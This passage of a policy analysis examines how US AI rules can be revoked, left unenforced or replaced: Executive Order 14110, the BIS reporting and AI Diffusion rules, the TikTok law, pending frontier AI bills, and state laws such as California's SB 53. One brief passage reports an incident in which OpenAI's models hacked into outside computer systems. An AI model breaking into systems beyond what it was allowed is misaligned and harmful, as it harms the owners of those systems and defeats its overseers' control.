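The row on popularity is a reason to be cautious about these models. *Between Two Fires* estimates that the odds of revocation fall by 83% when disapproval rises from 28% to 46%. Disapproval of Trump was above 46%, yet he revoked more of his predecessor's orders on his first day than Biden had in his first 100 days. Trump seems to have cared more about his own supporters than about the public as a whole, and the parties have moved further apart since the data ended in 2013.

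The row on legal basis fits what later happened to the order's parts. The rules on the government's own use of AI were the only major part backed by a recent statute, and most of them came back.

Order 14110 also did badly on Patashnik's test. It created some supporters inside the government, such as the chief AI officers, but nobody outside had built a business around the reports from AI developers. The developers bore the cost of reporting, while the benefit was a small reduction in risk for everyone, and people rarely organise to defend a benefit like that.

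The statistical averages alone would have greatly understated the risk. Adding the effect of a change of party to the 11% average gives a risk of about 16% over the next presidential term. By July 2024 the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, which was much better evidence than the averages. From then on, the order's survival depended almost entirely on who won the election. Even in October 2023, a careful observer could have seen that a long, prominent order signed a year before a close election was unlikely to outlast a change of party.

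It was harder to foresee that Trump would want some of the same tools back. Reports on powerful models are useful to any president who worries about what those models can do, just as regulatory review is useful to any president. The reporting duty might have survived if usefulness were enough. Biden had left both of Trump's first-term AI orders in place, one on research and one on the government's own use of AI.

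Biden put the reporting requirement for AI developers in the same order as provisions on civil rights, immigration and workers, and the 2024 Republican platform accused him of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. A president can revoke a whole order in one line, whereas rewriting it section by section takes weeks of negotiation among agencies. *Between Two Fires* gives this as a reason presidents prefer revocation when they want a large change. A short, separate order on reporting would have been just as easy to revoke, but Trump would have had less reason to revoke it on his first day.

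## How agency rules and acts of Congress are undone

Agency rules and statutes are harder to repeal than executive orders. Repealing a rule usually takes an agency many months, and only Congress can repeal a statute. But the executive can decline to enforce a rule or statute without repealing it, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with an export rule on AI chips and a law requiring the sale of TikTok.

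### How an agency makes and repeals a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and names the statute that allows it.
2. Anyone can comment, typically for 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule, with its reasons and its answers to the main objections.
4. The rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days later.
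5. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down.

The process often takes more than a year. An agency that wants to repeal the rule has to go through the same steps again, and three Supreme Court decisions established what reasons it must give.

In 1981 the Reagan administration's road safety agency dropped a rule that required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that most carmakers would choose belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. The Court applied the same standard to repealing a rule as to making one.

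*FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

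The third case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), concerned DACA, an Obama-era programme that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. The first Trump administration tried to end it in 2017. By five votes to four, the Court held that the department could end the programme but had not properly explained its decision. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the work permits, or how far people had built their lives around the programme. The ruling came seven months before the end of Trump's term, and DACA outlasted his administration.

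Obama's officials had created DACA with a memo, so the duty to give reasons can protect some policies that never went through notice and comment. It does not protect executive orders, because the Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president. Nobody could have used these cases to challenge the revocation of Order 14110.

An agency that loses in court can usually try again with better reasons, so these cases mostly protect a rule by delaying its repeal. Delay can be enough, since a presidential term lasts four years. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University found that agencies in Trump's first term lost, or backed down, in nearly 80% of the roughly 250 cases it tracked. Opponents presumably sued over the weakest decisions, so the figure overstates the risk to a carefully prepared repeal. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to skip notice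 and comment when repealing rules they considered clearly unlawful, which will save time only if courts accept it.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a rule much faster than an agency can. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to pass a resolution of disapproval, though the way it counts those days can stretch the period over several months. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers must override a veto. Once the resolution is enacted, the rule has no effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

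A president rarely agrees to cancel the work of his own agencies, so Congress mostly uses the Congressional Review Act after a new president takes office. If an agency finishes a rule in the last months of a presidency, the next Congress gets a new period to review it. In 2025, Congress could review rules from about the start of August 2024 onward. Congress cancelled one rule in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and more than a dozen in 2025.

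### The reporting rule that Commerce did not finish

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, was responsible for collecting the reports that Biden's order required from AI developers. In January 2024 BIS sent selected companies a one-time survey. It did not propose a permanent rule until September 11, 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

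The proposal covered companies that planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large computing cluster. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that BIS set the networking speed for a covered cluster at 300 gigabits per second, three times the figure in Biden's order. Companies would notify BIS every quarter, then have 30 days to answer its questions and seven days to answer any follow-up.

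The questions would always cover red-teaming results and the security of model weights, but BIS could also ask about other subjects. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out that officials could change their questions as AI changed, and argued that collecting the answers would give BIS knowledge and experience needed for more ambitious regulation. Companies that failed to answer would face civil or criminal penalties.

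BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information needed to administer the act. Earlier governments had mostly used it for one-off surveys of individual industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using an emergency statute to impose a permanent peacetime duty. Bullock thought the legal objection weak, because Congress had worded section 705 broadly and had expanded the definition of "national defense" to include areas such as energy and critical infrastructure. The companies best placed to sue didn't seem interested in doing so. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on how officials could use the information, but neither opposed mandatory reporting.

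Bullock therefore expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and by revoking Executive Order 14110 he removed the instruction to write one. The proposal appears to have lapsed, and officials didn't have to repeal it, answer comments or defend their reasons in court.

Finishing the rule late in 2024 might not have helped, because the new Congress could have reviewed it and Republicans held both chambers. If Congress had disapproved the rule, BIS would also have lost the power to issue a similar one under a later president. To avoid that review, BIS would have had to finish by about the end of July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. That would have been quick for a new kind of regulation, and the department took longer than that just to propose the rule.

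### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS did finish another major AI rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy the chips. BIS also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

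On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. It promised a formal repeal and a "much simpler" replacement. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the August 2025 target for a proposal had passed. The department sent a draft replacement to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that officials had considered requiring countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 or more chips. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration.

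Formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, 555 days after the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and a provision that extends US controls to certain foreign-made chips wherever they are going.

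The delay is surprising because BIS can change export controls without notice and comment, as it did in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the suspension of a different export rule. The most likely explanation is that the administration opposed the old policy but could not agree on a replacement. Non-enforcement let it drop the policy without choosing one.

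It also left companies unsure what the law was. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. The Commerce Department argued that its press release only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed, because the department had told staff not to enforce the rule against anyone and had described no further process for reaching a final decision. GAO therefore considered the announcement a new rule, which the department should have sent to Congress.

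The decision had little practical effect. Congress could have voted to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but Trump would have had to sign the resolution. Warren and ten other Democratic senators had already proposed a similar resolution in March 2026, *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), against the suspension of the other export rule. BIS extended that suspension in November.

Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule despite the announcement, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might decide to enforce the rule. An unenforced rule can therefore still influence companies, at least cautious ones.

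Non-enforcement also weakened other controls. In 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Diffusion Rule moved much of that requirement to another part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some companies no longer knew whether the requirement applied. Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that BIS had issued guidance about a year after the announcement, confirming that the requirement did apply.

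The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) summarises a July 2026 letter in which Warren argued that non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule had opened a second gap. She wrote that it had "created a foundry loophole". In January 2025, BIS had issued another rule to stop Huawei, the Chinese technology company, from ordering chips through front companies, as it had done at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Nobody has shown publicly how many chips, if any, got through the loophole.

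In the same document as the repeal, BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It restricted exports to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, with a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. From 2009 until then, the department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) from the law firm Wiley. Biden's customer checks for cloud providers had dealt with a related problem.

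Supporters of an ordinary regulation would have a better chance of saving it in court, since they would not face the limits on challenging export controls. But non-enforcement would be harder to challenge than repeal. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally let agencies decide when to enforce the law. It left open whether courts could intervene when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties under a statute.

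### How many consents a statute needs

A statute needs majorities in the House and Senate and the president's signature. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, it needs two-thirds of both chambers to become law. Committee chairs and party leaders can stop a bill earlier by never bringing it to a vote. Repealing a statute takes a new statute, which must go through the same process, so a statute has more veto points than an executive order or a rule.

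The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law of 2010, shows how hard it can be to repeal an act of Congress. Republicans spent seven years promising to repeal it. In 2017 they held the presidency and both chambers, and they used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Their last attempt that summer failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Trump had also promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, and he did so within hours of taking office in 2025.

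In December 2017 Republicans in Congress weakened the Affordable Care Act by cutting the penalty for going without insurance to zero, but they left the rest of the act mostly in place. A statute can therefore remain in force but lose one of its main provisions.

### How long laws and programmes last

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major US laws from the decades after the Second World War lasted before Congress significantly amended them. They found that a law's stability depended on the political conditions when it passed, features of the law itself and later politics. Their study is about amendment, which is much more common than outright repeal.

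In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied 2,059 federal domestic spending programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress had ended, cut or reorganised many of them, contrary to an old view in political science that government programmes almost never die. A programme was at greater risk when the party make-up of the current Congress differed more from that of the Congress that had created it.

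This resembles the finding that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with. The main danger in both cases is successors with different aims, although a statute's opponents need to win more than the presidency to repeal it. The two studies can't provide a survival rate for AI safety laws, because Congress has never passed one that regulates frontier models. They also didn't measure whether officials applied each law, which matters a lot for a statute that regulates powerful companies.

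### How a statute fails without repeal

Some statutes contain an expiry date, including the Defense Production Act and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks. The cybersecurity law lapsed on October 1, 2025, when Congress failed to agree on a budget, and Congress revived it six weeks later. Both laws had broad support. Opponents of a statute usually have to pass a repeal, but if it has an expiry date, they only have to delay the vote to renew it.

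Congress can also undo a law's effect without repealing it, by cutting off funding. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members on science and technology. The office closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it, but the law that established it is still in force.

Presidents can also try to withhold money themselves. A 1974 statute lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending and withhold the funds for up to 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the funds continued. An AI testing body could lose its funding in the same way, even if a statute authorized it.

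A president can also disable a body by dismissing its members. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance. That left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations or issue formal reports.

### The TikTok law

The clearest recent case of non-enforcement involves a law that both parties supported. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act as part of a larger package, by 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Biden signed it on April 24. The law's supporters feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw.

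The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's US business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or support TikTok, and violators faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, only if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that the parties had signed binding agreements.

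TikTok argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline in the US late on January 18 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to protect the companies that supported it. He then told the Attorney General not to enforce the law, and renewed the instruction four times.

| Trump's order | Told the Attorney General not to enforce the law until |
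|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025, approving a proposed sale | January 23, 2026 |

None of these orders used the extension that Congress had provided. The deadline had already passed when Trump signed the first order, there were no binding agreements to certify, and the pauses together lasted about four times as long as the law allowed.

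Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores in February 2025, after receiving letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi. A later administration could normally sue the companies for past violations, but Bondi tried to remove that risk by telling them that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. She argued that the law could not override the president's core duties in national security and foreign affairs. Many legal scholars rejected this argument because the Supreme Court had just upheld the law and a president has no general power to suspend a statute.

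Few people could have stopped him. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, and an outsider suing would have had to show a concrete injury. Congress could have objected but did not act.

ByteDance completed a deal on January 22, 2026, just over a year after the deadline, and a new joint venture took over the US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. Critics doubt that the deal complies, because the venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and the law forbids the two sides from cooperating to operate one.

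The statute still had some effect. ByteDance would probably not have given up control without it, and Trump could use the threat of enforcement in negotiations. But he decided when the sale happened and which terms were acceptable, even though Congress had tried to settle both. TikTok was also unusual because it had a huge audience and the president had campaigned on saving it. An obscure duty to report on AI training would be less tempting to suspend publicly, but far fewer people would notice if officials neglected it.

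### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by giving them fixed terms. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The independence of many agencies depends on that decision.

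*Trump v. Slaughter* directly challenges *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of misconduct. Lower courts ordered her return, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, as it had for members of labour and consumer safety agencies earlier that year. At argument in December, the government asked the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most justices seemed inclined to side with the president.

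If presidents can dismiss such officials at will, an AI commission with fixed terms would offer much less protection than it once would have. Its members could still insist on applying the law, but the president could replace them. In 2025 the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, and a new AI regulator could not easily claim the same status. Congress could instead make the regulator's duties more specific or give people outside the government a right to enforce them.

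### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*Slaughter* has less bearing on the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that all three would also set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

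| Proposal | What it would put in law | What it would leave to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator, evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | Whether to use that power, and how safe a model must be, since the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The same, plus a requirement to get approval before releasing an advanced model | How strictly to judge each model, and what to do if a company releases one without approval |
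| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | The same basic powers, plus government evaluators inside AI companies and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Whether to limit how fast capabilities grow, and how closely the evaluators look |

The FRONTIER Act's power to block models would protect nobody if officials chose not to use it. An administration that disliked regulation could leave the power unused without repealing anything or announcing a policy of non-enforcement.

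Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing a model, so inaction by the regulator would block releases rather than allow them. An administration hostile to the law would have to approve models carelessly or openly ignore unapproved releases, and outsiders would notice either more easily than inaction. But a president could do either, as Trump's treatment of the TikTok law shows. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby for quick approvals.

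The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act is probably the hardest part of the three proposals for a president to disable. If people harmed by a model can sue its developer, judges and juries can apply the law even if the Attorney General does not act. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, about six months before the next presidential inauguration. The new regulator would have little time to write rules or build support among companies before a new president could redirect it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

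### A statute that has lasted

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 has survived two changes of president. Congress passed it as part of the yearly defence bill, which Trump vetoed over unrelated provisions. Congress overrode the veto, and the act became law on January 1, 2021. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, created an advisory committee and authorised a network of research institutes. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. In July 2025, under Trump, the National Science Foundation announced another $100 million for AI research institutes.

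The act's survival is only weak evidence of how a law on frontier models would fare. Few people had a reason to attack the act, because it built on an order about AI research from Trump's first term, paid universities in many states, and required nothing of private companies. The three proposals, by contrast, would impose duties on some of the richest companies in the world. Even the initiative under the act ends in January 2031 unless Congress renews it.

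## State and European AI laws as a substitute for federal commitments

Congress has never passed a law regulating frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have, and so has the European Union. These laws impose some of the duties that AI developers no longer owe the US government. A president can't revoke them, but legislatures have delayed and weakened their own AI laws.

### California's SB 53

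Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Order 14110. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

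California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. To meet the definition, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

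A large developer must:

- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
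- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 also makes some voluntary commitments enforceable. A company still decides what to promise in its framework, but the state can penalise it for breaking those promises. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

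The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

That second change soon mattered, because SB 53 did not cover the incident when OpenAI's models hacked into outside computer systems in 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If a model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer usually does not have to report it. Wiener called the omission a mistake.

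Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53's main provisions, and the office appears to have brought none by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so neither the president nor the governor can simply order the office to ignore the law. But an attorney general who lost interest in SB 53 could leave it unenforced, much as the Justice Department did with the TikTok law.

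### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows California's law.

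According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Some differences between the New York and California laws remain.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
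| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act itself |

New York's new office can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Without new legislation, it could tighten the requirements as AI changes or loosen them under a different governor.

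Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring outside evaluation of models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that both of those states considered such a requirement and dropped it. It concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed and the ones closest to existing industry practice became law.

The laws mostly ask companies to publish what they were already writing. This probably makes the laws safer from repeal, because few companies will spend much effort fighting them. Anthropic supported SB 53, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. But because the laws require little that is new, they may not change what companies do very much.

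### A number that outlived its order

Order 14110 set its threshold of 10^26 operations only as a stopgap. Wiener's SB 1047 then used the same number, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. After Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 53 kept the number but dropped the cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original and final versions of New York's act both used 10^26, but only the original had a cost test. A Massachusetts bill also uses 10^26. CSIS reports that EU negotiators also used the order's threshold as a benchmark, though they chose a figure ten times lower.

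After Trump revoked the order, legislators kept using its definition of a frontier model. They needed a compute threshold that companies could check before they started training, and the order provided one that industry had already studied. The order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data had less influence, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

The computing threshold is harder to change in California's law than it was in Biden's order. His Commerce Secretary could have updated it at any time. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. That could become a problem if developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that the threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, even though CAISI had found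 them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones.

It isn't clear how many models the threshold covers. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list almost certainly leaves out some affected companies, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Anthropic has no model on the list, but in December 2025 it published a framework to comply with SB 53.

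### Which of the order's duties came back

SB 53 replaces some of the order's reporting duties, but not the ones that would have given the government early warning.

| Order 14110 required companies to | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs | None |
| Report who owned and held a model's weights | None |
| Report how they protected training and the weights | Publish a general description of how they secure unreleased weights |
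| Hand over the results of red-teaming | Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model, and send the state summaries for models used internally |
| Report the location and total power of large computing clusters | None |
| (No duty to report incidents) | Report critical safety incidents to the state |

Under the order, officials would have known about a large training run before it finished, but under SB 53 they may not hear of a model until the company starts using it internally or selling it. However, SB 53 lets anyone read a company's framework and compare it with what the company does, whereas the order's reports were secret. The law also adds a duty to report incidents.

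The federal government has no right to any of the reports that companies send to California. The state's attorney general or its emergency office can choose to share incident reports with the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 also protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to a federal authority. But a president who wanted the information Biden was entitled to would have to ask a state for it, and the state wouldn't have most of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, argues that California itself still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

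SB 53 includes a provision for changes in federal policy. If California's Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's requirement, companies can follow the federal version instead. If the federal version later falls short, the office must withdraw its approval, and the state requirement applies again. A future president who revoked an approved federal scheme would therefore bring California's requirement back into force.

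### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a "national policy framework" for AI. He wanted to keep the 50 states from each regulating AI differently. The order could not pre-empt state AI laws, though news reports often said it did.

Under the Constitution, the Constitution itself, treaties and acts of Congress override conflicting state law. An agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. A president's instruction can do so only if the Constitution or a statute gives it that force. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because Congress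 had not authorised the president to override state law. EPIC makes the same argument about AI in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Trump's order therefore works indirectly. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. He told agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with such laws, including leftover funds from a large broadband programme. He also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to consider whether they could use their existing powers to override state rules.

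Lawsuits have had some effect, though not on frontier safety laws. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI had filed two weeks earlier against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This appears to have been the government's first attempt to have a state AI law struck down since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. In August, the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

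A suit against SB 53 would probably have a better chance on free speech grounds than on the argument in Trump's order that states are regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened the commerce argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers must keep pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though nearly all of those farmers are in other states. On free speech, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled certain kinds of content. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 also compels it to speak on a controversial subject, though reports on safety testing look more like ordinary commercial disclosures.

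Funding conditions have had less visible effect. No state appears to have lost federal money over a frontier AI law. The president can't set grant conditions at will, since Congress controls spending and states are entitled to know the terms when they accept the money. Some grant programmes do give agencies discretion, so the threat to withhold money is credible, but Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois still passed its law the following year.

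Political pressure may have worked better than either. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Republican legislators that it opposed one of their own members' AI transparency bill, and the bill failed. The Democrats who govern California and New York had much less reason to listen.

### Congress and pre-emption

Congress could override these laws, but several attempts have failed. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their main budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, House Republicans looked for another bill they could add similar language to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again.

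The White House then sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026, which included overriding "cumbersome" state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). By September, Congress had stalled on AI legislation, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). None of the three main bills pending in December, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws.

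Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. The gains make federal pre-emption of those laws harder to predict, because Democrats have mostly opposed it on its own but might accept it in exchange for strong federal rules.

Under such a deal, California's duties on developers would end at once, because SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a later administration then declined to enforce the federal standard, neither California nor the federal government would be policing frontier developers. A pre-emption clause that lapsed when federal enforcement stopped would reduce this risk but would be difficult to write.

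SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The clause is probably meant to protect classified work, but a determined administration might use it to exempt a company from some of the law's requirements without a vote in Congress.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's experience shows that a state can abandon an AI law without any action by Congress. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI discrimination. Companies that built or used AI to help decide who got a job, a mortgage or a university place would have had to guard against discrimination, assess their systems and tell people about them. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with doubts and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

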